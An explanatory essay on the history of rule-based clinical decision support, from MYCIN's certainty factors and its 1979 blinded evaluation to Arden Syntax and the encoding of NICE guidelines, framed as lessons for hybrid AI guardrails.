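# What decades of rule-based clinical decision support teach about hybrid AI safeguards

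## Rules, learned models and the ways a rule can fail

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice, reminders or warnings. A typical system compares facts about a patient (age, diagnoses, drugs, laboratory results) with a store of medical knowledge, then gives a recommendation to a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, who decides what to do. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces computer-based CDS to the 1970s, when MYCIN, a program that advised on treating serious infections, was developed. Those early systems connected poorly to other hospital systems and were slow to use. Most CDS now runs inside the electronic health record, where it appears as pop-up alerts, reminders, ready-made sets of orders or note templates.

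Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models available, now build guardrails, which do a similar job to rule-based clinical decision support. A guardrail checks what goes into or comes out of a model. It is separate from the model's training, so it can block a dangerous request even if the model would have answered it. People compare the two because both rely on someone writing down in advance what counts as dangerous, and hospitals have about fifty years of experience with how that goes wrong.

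### Rules and learned models

A rule is a hand-written instruction to do or show something if certain facts hold, and a rule engine is the software that runs such rules. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making* (Alnattah, Jajroudi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engine that checks a patient's history, current medications and lab results against stored rules and recommends a treatment. A rule's action can range from displaying a line of information that the prescriber may or may not read to a "hard stop", which prevents the prescriber from going on with the order.

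A learned model's behaviour is fitted to data, not written out by a person. In a model that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), for example, a training procedure sets how much a fast pulse adds to the risk. It does this by finding the weights that best reproduce what happened to patients in past records. The output is usually a score, such as a 37% risk, and something else has to turn that score into an action.

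The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the US agency that certifies health-record software, had to define this distinction in law. ONC (2024) defined predictive decision support as support based on models that "derive relationships from training data". This definition would likely include a sepsis predictor fitted to large data sets. It would likely exclude the SOFA index, which grades organ failure, because experts set its scoring by consensus, and body-mass index, because it is simple arithmetic.

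ONC also puts estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), the standard estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, on the learned side. Laboratories compute it mainly from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and clinicians read it off the results page much as they read a sodium level. But the equation came from fitting a formula to patient data. A rule that begins "if eGFR is below 30" therefore takes its input from a small learned model, though the rule's author may never have thought of it that way.

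Interest in combining rules with language models comes from each having strengths the other lacks. Anyone can open a rule and see why it fired, and the same facts will always produce the same result. But a rule needs those facts in structured fields and can do little with a paragraph of a doctor's notes. A language model can read the paragraph, but it can also report, in fluent prose, things the paragraph does not contain.

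### Where a rule can sit

A hybrid safeguard combines hand-written rules with a learned model. The rules can go before the model, after it or around it.

A rule can screen inputs before they reach the model. In a hospital, it might discard a recorded heart rate of 900 before a risk model uses it. In a chatbot, it is the prompt filter that *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) places between the user and the main model.

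A rule can run after a model and check its output. For example, when a language model drafts a prescription, a rule can reject the draft if the dose exceeds the permitted maximum. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, call this arrangement "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". The rule admits the proposal, refuses it with a reason, or narrows it. In their "Model as Sensor" pattern, the model reads a document and proposes facts, and a rule accepts a fact only if, for example, the supporting quotation occurs in the text. This rule also checks output, but the output is a reading of the document rather than a decision.

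The rules around a model are easier to overlook. They determine who gets a score, the threshold above which a score triggers an alert or a block, and what happens next. For example, the rules for a sepsis model might be to score every adult on the general wards each hour, page the nurse if the score passes 0.6, and not page again for eight hours. These rules are separate from the model, so lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 would page nurses more often without any change to the model.

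One system can use all of these positions at once. The check can also be a learned model instead of a strict rule. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes guardrails that are learned classifiers, which sort prompts and replies into categories such as self-harm or hate speech. People still write the list of categories and decide what the system does when one is detected.

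A safeguard also needs a policy for checks that return nothing. A fail-closed policy treats an unknown or failed check as dangerous and either blocks the action or warns the user. Handschuh and colleagues build this into a pattern they call "Fail-Safe Union", in which the system collects verdicts from several sources, applies the strictest, and treats a missing verdict as a reason for caution.

### One kidney warning, four failures

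Take an invented rule. The kidneys clear drug X from the body, so it builds up in patients whose kidneys work badly. A hospital's pharmacists write:

> IF the patient's latest eGFR is below 30 AND a clinician orders drug X, THEN show a warning.

It's a sensible rule, and it can fail in at least four ways.

The first is a specification gap, where the rule's author failed to cover a case or covered it wrongly, so a correctly built rule still does the wrong thing. The pharmacists had long-standing kidney disease in mind. If a patient's kidneys fail suddenly overnight, the morning's eGFR is still 55 because creatinine takes time to accumulate, and no warning appears. A specification gap can also cause unnecessary warnings. The software recognises drug X through a value set, the list of codes that a rule treats as one concept. If the pharmacists include the code for a skin cream that barely enters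 the blood, the warning will appear for people in no danger.

In an input failure, the rule is sound but the data reaching it are missing, miscoded, in the wrong unit or misread. For example, some laboratories report creatinine in milligrams per decilitre and others in micromoles per litre, which gives a number about 88 times larger for the same amount. If an interface drops the unit, a worrying 2.0 milligrams per decilitre can be read as 2.0 micromoles per litre. The computed eGFR is then far too high, and the patient gets drug X without a warning. The number can also be accurate but belong to another patient. *Tracing the Progression of Sepsis in Critically Ill Children* reports as a limitation that its own rule-based system could not recognise a badly taken sample or a mismatched specimen.

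A rule can also fail when data are missing. If a patient has no kidney test on file, the record shows no eGFR below 30, so the rule as written gives no warning. A fail-closed version would warn that there is no recent result. That is safer for this patient, but it would also produce a warning for every other patient without a recent test, most of whom are probably fine.

Staleness occurs when changes in codes, medicine, software or use make a once-correct rule wrong. For example, the pharmacy installs a new catalogue that gives drug X a new code, but the value set still holds the old one. Or new evidence moves the safe limit from 30 to 45, but the rule still uses 30. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* lists changes to data codes, terminologies and outside modules among the common causes of CDS defects, and adds that a defect which produces too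 few alerts can go undetected for a long time. This is a silent failure, in which a safeguard stops acting and nobody notices because nothing visible happens. People complain to the pharmacy within days if there are too many warnings, but they may have no reason to complain when warnings stop.

Finally, a prescriber can dismiss a correct warning even when the system works as intended. An override is a user dismissing an alert and going ahead with the original action. It isn't always a mistake; a kidney specialist may have chosen drug X deliberately, at a quarter of the dose. The worry is alert fatigue, a decline in attention to alerts caused by frequent exposure to unhelpful ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* treats high override rates as the behavioural side of alert fatigue and a drift towards quick, habitual judgement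 as the mental side. It seems better to keep overrides and fatigue separate, because the computer logs only the overrides and fatigue has to be inferred. Many overrides might result from fatigued doctors or from poor warnings, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

Other papers classify these failures differently. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists inadequate logic, incorrect knowledge content, interface problems and conflicts between alerts. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis, separates errors that the screen design provokes from errors in the system itself, a distinction that suits questions of liability. The four categories used here are based on the repair each failure needs. A specification gap requires rewriting the rule, and an input failure requires fixing the data feed. Staleness requires someone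 whose job is to keep checking that the rules are current. Ignored warnings usually require changing how often they appear and who sees them.

These categories of failure overlap. Alnattah and colleagues list a French project that ran into the limits of a standard kidney-function formula in older patients. This could be called an input failure, because the number was off, or a specification gap, because whoever wrote the rule should have known the formula's limits. One kind of failure can also cause another. A prescriber who has dismissed forty warnings about skin cream is less likely to read the forty-first carefully, even if it is about a tablet.

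### Counting right and wrong alerts

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a rule or model flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. The person receiving an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is the share of patients who have the condition.

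The formula takes only a few steps. Start with N patients.

1. The number of true cases is N × prevalence. The system flags a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity, so correct alerts number N × prevalence × sensitivity.
2. The number of non-cases is N × (1 − prevalence). The system wrongly flags a fraction equal to 1 − specificity, so false alerts number N × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity).
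3. PPV is correct alerts divided by all alerts. N appears in every term and cancels.

PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

This is Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of an alert given the disease into the probability of the disease given an alert. *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives the formula directly from it.

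Now suppose a condition affects 1% of patients, and a model detects it with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 10,000 patients:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

The PPV is 90 / 1,080, or about 8%, so eleven of every twelve alerts are false even though the model is 90% accurate. Healthy patients greatly outnumber sick ones, and the model wrongly flags a tenth of the 9,900 healthy patients, producing 990 false alerts against 90 true ones. Perfect sensitivity would raise the PPV only to 9%, whereas raising specificity to 99% instead would bring it to 48%.

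Prevalence affects PPV just as strongly. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) repeats an example from Germany's public health institute, about a rapid COVID-19 test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The same test has a PPV of 2.0% when 5 people in 10,000 are infected and 81.6% when 1,000 in 10,000 are. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* cautions that sensitivity and specificity are only roughly stable from one population to another, but a PPV measured in intensive care is a poor guide to how useful the same alert would be in a family doctor's office.

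All of these figures assume a fixed threshold. Lowering it makes the model flag more true cases and more healthy people, while raising it reduces both. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUROC measures only ranking. It includes neither a threshold nor prevalence, so a hospital can't use it to work out how many alerts to expect each day or how many of them will be right.

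The same arithmetic applies to combined checks. *Optimization of Case Definitions for Sensitivity as a Preventive Strategy* gives formulas for an alarm that sounds when either of two signs is positive, which hold if the two err independently. Such an alarm misses a case only when both checks miss it, but gives a false alert when either check does. If each check has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, combining them this way raises sensitivity to 99% but lowers specificity to 81%. At 1% prevalence, the pair catches 99 of the 100 cases in the table instead of 90, but produces 1,881 false alerts instead of 990, for a PPV of 5%. Requiring both checks to be positive raises the PPV to 45%, but misses 19 of the 100 cases.

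## 1972 to the early 1990s: MYCIN and the first medical expert systems

MYCIN, the best known of the early medical expert systems, began as a plan for a prescription alert. In 1972 a group at Stanford University was working on a program that warned of dangerous drug combinations, and it wanted another to check doctors' antibiotic prescriptions. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes two obstacles. The program would need a specialist's knowledge of how to choose antibiotics in order to recognise a bad prescription. It would also need data from three separate Stanford computers, which served the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and the bacteriology laboratory.

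The group got around the second difficulty by having a doctor type in the facts. A program that held a specialist's knowledge and took its facts from a doctor could give advice as easily as raise an alert, so the group turned the planned alert system into a consultation program. Researchers call this kind of program an expert system. It has a knowledge base, which holds what specialists know about a subject, and a separate inference engine, which applies that knowledge to a case.

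### Rules, goals and questions

Doctors often have to treat a serious infection before the laboratory has identified the organism. MYCIN's task was to work out which organisms were likely and then choose drugs to cover them. It started with infections of the blood and later took in meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Its knowledge base grew to about 500 rules, according to van Melle in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. One of them, in plain English, runs:

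> IF the organism is gram-negative (it does not retain a standard laboratory dye) AND it is rod-shaped AND it grows without oxygen, THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, which means starting from a goal and looking for facts that would settle it. To identify an organism, for example, the program collects every rule that draws a conclusion about identity, including the one above. That rule depends on whether the organism grows without oxygen, so establishing this becomes a new goal, and the program collects the rules that bear on it. It prompts the physician for a fact only when its rules can't supply it. If the physician doesn't know, the program skips the rule.

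In one sample consultation, the patient is a 55-year-old man with a gram-negative rod in his blood. The physician answers around fifty questions about him, mostly in a word or two. MYCIN then lists four likely organisms and recommends gentamicin, a single antibiotic that covers all four, at a dose based on his weight.

The physician could also type WHY instead of answering. When MYCIN asked whether the laboratory had added a certain enzyme to a blood culture, WHY displayed the rule under consideration, which treated the added enzyme as weak evidence (0.4) that the organism was a contaminant. A second WHY showed that the program would use that conclusion to determine whether the patient had a significant infection. This was more useful than a bare recommendation, but the program could show only the rule, not the medical knowledge behind it. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*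 argues that such rules condense underlying models of disease, and that people could understand and modify a system more easily if its builders made those models explicit.

### The arithmetic of certainty factors

Few conclusions about infections are certain, so most of MYCIN's rules carried a certainty factor (CF), a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Physicians could attach one to an answer as well. For evidence in favour of a conclusion, the calculation went like this:

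1. Take the lowest CF among the rule's conditions. If it is 0.2 or less, the rule does not apply.
2. Multiply that number by the rule's own CF.
3. If another rule has already supported the same conclusion, combine the two results as CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1).

In the *Bacteroides* rule, for example, the laboratory may be certain that the organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped, while the physician is only 0.7 sure that it grows without oxygen. Multiplying the lowest CF, 0.7, by the rule's own CF of 0.6 gives 0.42. If a second rule, based on where the infection started, supports *Bacteroides* with a CF of 0.5, the combined CF is 0.42 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.42) = 0.71. The second rule removes half of the doubt that the first one left. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total can approach 1 but never pass it.

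MYCIN's original formula could give a single piece of contrary evidence too much weight. The program totalled the evidence for a conclusion and subtracted the total against it. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the first total to 0.999, yet a single opposing rule at 0.8 would cut the result to 0.199, just under the 0.2 cutoff. The program would then discard a conclusion that nearly all the evidence favoured. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the team's later account of the method, reports that this occasionally led to wrong inferences. Around 1977 the team changed the formula to divide the difference by 1 minus the smaller total, which gives about 0.99 in the same example.

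A deeper objection concerned independence. In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976), Adams showed that the combination formula follows from ordinary probability theory if the findings are statistically independent. Many clinical findings are not independent; fever, for example, tends to quicken the pulse. If fever and a fast pulse each support a diagnosis of infection with a certainty factor of 0.5, the formula gives 0.75 for the two together, even though the pulse adds little information once the fever is known.

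Assuming that findings are independent also limits the numbers an expert can consistently assign, but MYCIN's experts did not work under this limit. In Adams's example, a disease has a prior probability of 1 in 11, and one finding supports it with a strength of 0.7. A second independent finding can then have a strength of at most about 0.04, because a higher value would make the probability of disease exceed 1.

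Adams also showed that certainty factors could rank diagnoses wrongly, because they measure how much the evidence changes belief in a diagnosis, not how probable the diagnosis is. If evidence raises the probability of one disease from 0.8 to 0.9, that disease gets a CF of 0.5. If the same evidence raises the probability of a second disease from 0.2 to 0.8, the second gets a CF of 0.75 and ranks higher, even though it is still less likely. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) later found that the original definition of a certainty factor was inconsistent with the functions for combining them, and proposed changing the definition to fit.

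In its defence, the team mainly argued that MYCIN gave good advice anyway. Adams accepted this and suggested it was because the program's chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* adds that often only one rule bore on a conclusion, so the program had nothing to combine.

In 1979 two members of the project, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, tested how much the exact certainty factors (CFs) mattered by rerunning ten meningitis cases with every rule's CF rounded to a coarser scale. When they rounded to the nearest 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases, but the treatment changed in none. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. One antibiotic can kill many kinds of bacteria, so MYCIN could list the wrong organism and still recommend the right drug.

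This is decent evidence that the CFs didn't need to be precise. It is weaker evidence that assuming independence was harmless, since rounding the CFs doesn't remove double counting. MYCIN could also tolerate imprecision partly because one antibiotic often works against several organisms. The team conceded that if MYCIN had needed to name a single best diagnosis, there would have been reason to doubt that it was the one with the highest CF.

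### Getting rules out of experts

The builders found that turning a specialist's knowledge into rules was slow work. *Knowledge Engineering* describes a cycle in which the expert explained a rule in English and a programmer, the "knowledge engineer", put it into the system. The programmer then reran old cases to check whether the change had broken anything and took any problems back to the expert. Next, the expert tried new cases until something went wrong, and the cycle began again.

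Some experts wanted to see similar rules before writing a new one, although the MYCIN team had assumed they could write each rule without looking at the others. The main reason was that they found it hard to choose a certainty factor in isolation. Judging which of two findings is stronger evidence is easier than deciding that one of them deserves 0.6. Experts also sometimes needed to know how the program would combine a new rule with the existing ones, a detail the team had hoped to spare them.

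This became a pressing issue when Victor Yu, the physician writing the meningitis rules, gave many small clinical clues CFs between 0.05 and 0.2. No single clue was enough to establish anything, but several together could pass the 0.2 cutoff. In February 1976 emails reprinted in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, Clancey objected that some combinations might make no clinical sense. A doctor who saw all the clues at once might ask why the patient had been given steroids, whereas the program would just add up the numbers. Yu's alternative was to write a separate rule for each meaningful combination, which would have taken far more rules, with no assurance of covering every case.

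Another member of the project, Jan Aikins, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without damaging the system. Aikins also passed on a warning from a Stanford specialist that experts elsewhere would probably disagree with Stanford's numbers.

Physicians could also misread MYCIN's questions. One question was whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate", and the rule worked properly only if the physician meant the same by that word as the rule's author. Rule authors could supply a clarification for users who asked. In the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, for instance, the physician can get a definition of a "risk factor for tuberculosis". But a physician who felt sure of the meaning had no reason to ask, and a misunderstanding would then be an input failure.

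### The blinded evaluation of 1979

An earlier trial of MYCIN on blood infections had encouraging results, but they were hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the computer and disagreed with one another about the right treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore used a blinded design in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979.

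A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, with no more than three viral cases. The researchers gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow in the field, a resident and a medical student. Counting the treatment the hospital's own doctors had given, each case had ten prescriptions.

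Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, judged the prescriptions. The judges didn't know who had written each prescription or that a computer was involved. Each judge first wrote down a preferred treatment, then rated every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. In the table, "acceptable" includes both of the first two ratings.

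| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority of judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists (range) | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 to 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| The hospital's own doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
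| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest share of acceptable ratings, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, so it is safer to conclude only that it prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists on these cases. It also used drugs more sparingly than the hospital's doctors, who had given two or three drugs in eight of the cases, although one or none would have been enough in six of those eight.

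Disagreement among the judges partly explains why the winning score was only 65%. In one case, four judges chose penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while the other four added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable, so no prescriber could have satisfied all eight.

The study tested prescribing from a written summary by someone who had already examined the patient and noted what mattered. It therefore couldn't show how MYCIN would do if a hurried doctor left something out. Yu and colleagues noted some protection against such omissions. One patient had a purple rash that suggested a particular bacterium, but MYCIN would have treated for that bacterium even without the rash, because of the patient's age and spinal fluid. All ten patients had infectious meningitis, so the study also couldn't show how often MYCIN would wrongly diagnose it in people who didn't have it. Nobody was treated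 on MYCIN's advice, and Yu and colleagues listed its acceptability to doctors, effect on patients, cost and legal implications as open questions.

### Why MYCIN never entered routine care

Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the team's account of why, says the program was fully operational and could have gone into a clinical trial with little extra effort. The team did not run the trial because it expected doctors to reject the program for "mundane reasons".

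Time was the most obvious obstacle to using MYCIN. A doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions, and when the computer was busy a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour. Many of the questions asked for laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. The team considered linking the machines but lacked the resources, and it knew that a shared research computer couldn't give doctors a reliable service. Most doctors also seemed content with how they already chose antibiotics, so they had little reason to spend half an hour on a consultation, although the study of the county hospital suggests that they could have used some help.

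The rules also needed constant upkeep. Active work on MYCIN stopped in late 1978, as its two main infectious disease experts were leaving Stanford and money for extending the knowledge base was hard to find. Within five years, a new generation of antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections, and MYCIN's unchanged rules were out of date because they didn't include the new drugs. Liability also remained unsettled, but the team attributed the decision to practical obstacles, not fear of lawsuits.

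MYCIN's questions made it slow, but they also let a physician check the facts before any rule used them. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes advice that draws on two sources, the stored rules and the facts the physician enters. A physician who had read the chart and seen the patient decided how to answer questions such as whether the patient's immune system was weakened, and could discount a spoiled sample or notice that a result belonged to someone else. A direct link to the laboratory would have saved most of the typing but removed this check.

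The team's next program, ONCOCIN, helped doctors follow cancer treatment plans and went into limited use at a Stanford clinic in May 1981. It gave advice while doctors entered data on a screen that looked like the paper form they would otherwise have had to fill in. Entering the data took five to seven minutes, and doctors could enter items in any order and leave most of them blank.

### INTERNIST-1 and the "Greek Oracle"

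Other groups tried to cover far more of medicine. INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, attempted diagnosis across general internal medicine. It stored its knowledge as disease profiles rather than if-then rules. Each profile listed the findings associated with a disease, with one number for how strongly each finding suggests the disease and another for how often patients with the disease have it.

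Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, tested the program on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as diagnostic exercises. The patients had 43 confirmed diagnoses. INTERNIST-1 found 25, the doctors who had treated the patients found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases for the journal found 35. The program's score was creditable for such hard cases, but Miller and colleagues judged it too unreliable for clinical use. Among other faults, it couldn't reason about anatomy or the order in which symptoms had appeared.

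By the early 1990s doctors could buy diagnostic programs. *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner, Webster et al., 1994) compared Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR (a successor to INTERNIST-1) on 105 challenging cases from expert clinicians. The correct diagnosis appeared on a program's list in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. On average, the experts considered only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses on a list relevant. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but considered relevant when they saw them.

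Such a list would disappoint a doctor who wanted a definite answer, but it might help one who wanted ideas. Miller and Masarie had already argued for that second use in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990). Under the oracle model, a doctor who can't solve a case enters the facts into a computer and waits for a diagnosis. Miller, who had helped build INTERNIST-1, and Masarie objected that a doctor who has examined a patient knows more than anyone can type into a program, and can tell which of its suggestions are absurd. They wanted the doctor to stay in charge and use the program for particular jobs, such as finding out which diseases could explain an odd pair of symptoms.

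The argument is persuasive about the division of labour, and the 1994 results fit it well. But doctors have to decide to open a toolkit, just as they had to decide to consult MYCIN, so neither helps a doctor who is confidently making a mistake.

### HELP: narrow rules on hospital data

HELP (Health Evaluation through Logical Processing), which Homer Warner and colleagues developed from the late 1960s onwards, was the information system at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City, Utah. It stored laboratory results, drug orders and other data in coded form in a shared patient record, and it ran rules on the record as new data arrived, without a doctor having to start a consultation. This is forward chaining, in which the facts set off the rules. For example, if a patient was taking digoxin, a heart drug that becomes more dangerous when potassium is low, a low potassium result could trigger a warning.

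Each rule dealt with a small question. HELP could detect a bad combination of a drug and a blood result without diagnosing the patient. This was close to the Stanford group's original 1972 plan, and HELP's builders could carry it out because they had the linked data that Stanford lacked.

Classen, Pestotnik and colleagues (1991), in *Computerized Surveillance of Adverse Drug Events in Hospital Patients*, used HELP to look for harm from medicines among 36,653 patients over 18 months. Its rules, much simpler than MYCIN's, flagged signs such as a high drug level in the blood or an order for an antidote, and staff then checked whether a drug had caused harm. They confirmed 731 cases, while the hospital's traditional methods found only nine in the same period. The study measured detection but not whether patients' health improved.

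Computer advice in general also did better in trials when its aims were modest. Wyatt, of University College London, reported in a later commentary on MYCIN that advice on diagnosis had improved medical practice in one of five trials, while advice on treatment or prevention had done so in 33 of 45. Five trials are too few to dismiss diagnostic programs, and the two groups of trials probably differed in other ways too, but it is still easier to remind doctors of something they have forgotten than to diagnose better than they do.

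HELP later became one of the models for Arden Syntax, a standard format for sharing medical rules between hospitals. HELP depended on accurate patient records. A MYCIN user could decline to enter an impossible potassium result, but a HELP rule acted on whatever value the laboratory system had stored.

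## 1989 to 2026: turning written guidelines into executable rules

MYCIN's builders got their rules by interviewing specialists. Later rule authors could often start from a clinical guideline, a document in which a professional body or government agency recommends care for a condition. *Ontologies Applied in Clinical Decision Support System Rules* (Jing, Min and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 81 publications on decision support and found that guidelines were the most common source of rules, used in 36 of the publications.

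Many guideline recommendations look like rules because they tell the reader what to do if certain facts hold. But guideline committees write for clinicians, who can fill gaps in a recommendation by drawing on their training and looking at the patient. The person who turns a guideline into software (the encoder) has to fill those gaps in advance, for every patient the rule will apply to.

### One recommendation, twelve decisions

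The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes guidelines for England and Wales. One of its recommendations on suspected cancer appears as an example in Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*. It asks doctors to "consider an urgent CT scan" for people aged 60 or over who have lost weight and also have back pain, abdominal pain, diarrhoea, constipation, nausea, vomiting or new-onset diabetes. The logic is easy to write down:

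> IF the patient is 60 or over AND has weight loss AND has at least one of the seven other problems, THEN consider an urgent CT scan.

This is a faithful translation, but it can't run on a patient's record yet. The encoder still has to decide:

1. How much weight loss counts: one kilogram, or 5% of body weight?
2. Over what period?
3. Does it count if the patient was dieting?
4. Is a doctor's note of weight loss enough, or should the software compare two weighings?
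5. How recent must the other problem be? Back pain from 2009 may still be on file.
6. How new is "new-onset" diabetes?
7. What shows that a patient has diabetes: a diagnosis on the problem list, a blood test or a prescription?
8. Which codes belong in the value set for each symptom? Do stomach cramps count as abdominal pain?
9. If nobody has recorded the patient's weight, should the rule assume no weight loss?
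10. Should the rule skip a patient who had a CT scan last month?
11. What should the software do to make a doctor "consider" a scan? NICE uses "consider" where the evidence is weaker than for "offer", so a hard stop would be too strong, but a pop-up, a line in a side panel and a ready-made order would all fit.
12. When should the rule run, and who should see the result?

Suppose a 61-year-old has lost three kilograms on a diet and has an old entry for back pain in their record. Two encoders could cite the same guideline sentence and still write different rules, one that would recommend a scan for this patient and one that would do nothing.

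The ninth decision, how to treat missing facts, is easy to make by accident. Gupta and colleagues used a logic language that treats any fact missing from the program as false. Another of their rules recommends a particular CT scan for patients with an abnormal pancreas and no jaundice. If a doctor sees jaundice but doesn't record it, the software will treat the patient as having none and apply the wrong rule. Gupta and colleagues recommend that real systems distinguish absent findings from unknown ones.

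Some guideline recommendations contain no logic to encode. *Modelling clinical narrative as computable knowledge* (Scott, Heigl and colleagues) describes a volunteer project in 2022 and 2023 to encode part of NICE's guideline on type 2 diabetes. One recommendation tells doctors to agree an individual blood-sugar target with each patient, so there is no single number to put in a rule. The volunteers also struggled with NICE's diagram of drug treatment. They concluded that it showed how clinicians think about the problem but did not specify a full sequence of steps.

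### Arden Syntax and the curly braces problem

Hospitals could save a great deal of work if one made these decisions and the others copied the result. In 1989 researchers met at Arden Homestead in New York State to design a common format for sharing the results, which became Arden Syntax. Health Level Seven (HL7), a standards organisation for medical data, later took it over.

Arden Syntax stores each rule in a file called a Medical Logic Module (MLM). *Knowledge-Based Query Construction Using the CDSS Knowledge Base for Efficient Evidence Retrieval* describes its parts. Some record the title, author, purpose and citations, which help people maintain the rule and find it again. The working parts are the data the rule needs, the event that sets it off, the logic and the action. A simplified module for the digoxin warning in the previous section might look like this:

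```
data:    potassium := read last {local query for blood potassium};
         digoxin   := read exist {local query for digoxin orders};
evoke:   a new potassium result arrives;
logic:   if potassium < 3.3 and digoxin then conclude true;
action:  write "Low potassium in a patient taking digoxin";
```

Arden Syntax standardises everything in a rule except the database queries, which each hospital writes for itself inside curly braces. Hospitals stored their data in different ways, so the format's designers had no common structure to refer to. A second hospital can copy the rule's logic but must rewrite the queries, a difficulty known as the "curly braces problem".

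Rewriting the queries takes clinical judgment as well as programming. For example, red blood cells that break in the sample tube leak potassium, which can make a low level look normal. One hospital's query might exclude these damaged samples while another's includes them. Both hospitals would be running the same published rule, but the second would miss some patients who needed the warning.

Rules can be hard to share even within one organisation. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* (Zhou, Karipineni and colleagues, 2012) found that staff at Partners HealthCare, a group of hospitals and clinics around Boston, used ten tools to write rules, with no shared model of patient data. One tool held about 2,300 medication rules that worked only in the outpatient record system. Other parts of Partners could probably have used these rules, but only by copying them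 out by hand.

Rules written in different tools could also conflict. One set might identify diabetic patients from laboratory values and another from the problem list, a choice that is the seventh decision in the CT example. One tool held 352 dosing rules for patients with poor kidney function, and another held 244 for elderly patients. If a drug appeared in both, a staff member had to choose which rule to use, with advice from specialists. Zhou and colleagues point out that a shared tool would make these conflicts easier to find but wouldn't prevent them, since some patients are both elderly and have poor kidney function.

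### What later formats added

An MLM encodes one decision, but a guideline may describe months of care in which each step depends on what happened before. In the 1990s, several research groups designed formats for whole guidelines. *What Role Can Process Mining Play in Recurrent Clinical Guidelines Issues?* summarises a 2003 comparison of seven of these formats, which found that all could represent a guideline as a plan of actions carried out over time.

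| Format | What it added | Use now |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline Interchange Format (GLIF) | Flowcharts of decisions and actions, which can contain smaller flowcharts | Mainly research |
| Asbru | Detailed timing, and the intention behind each part of a plan | Mainly research |
| PROforma | Decisions that weigh arguments for and against each option | Specialist projects, including COVID-19 guidance in 2020 |
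| Guideline Elements Model (GEM) | Labels on the guideline's own text, linking rules to the sentences behind them | Mainly research |
| Clinical Quality Language (CQL) with FHIR | A standard language for the logic and a standard structure for patient data | The main open standards for new decision support |
| WHO SMART guidelines | A staged route from the text to software, with shared data definitions | World Health Organization guidance; NICE's diabetes project borrowed its method |

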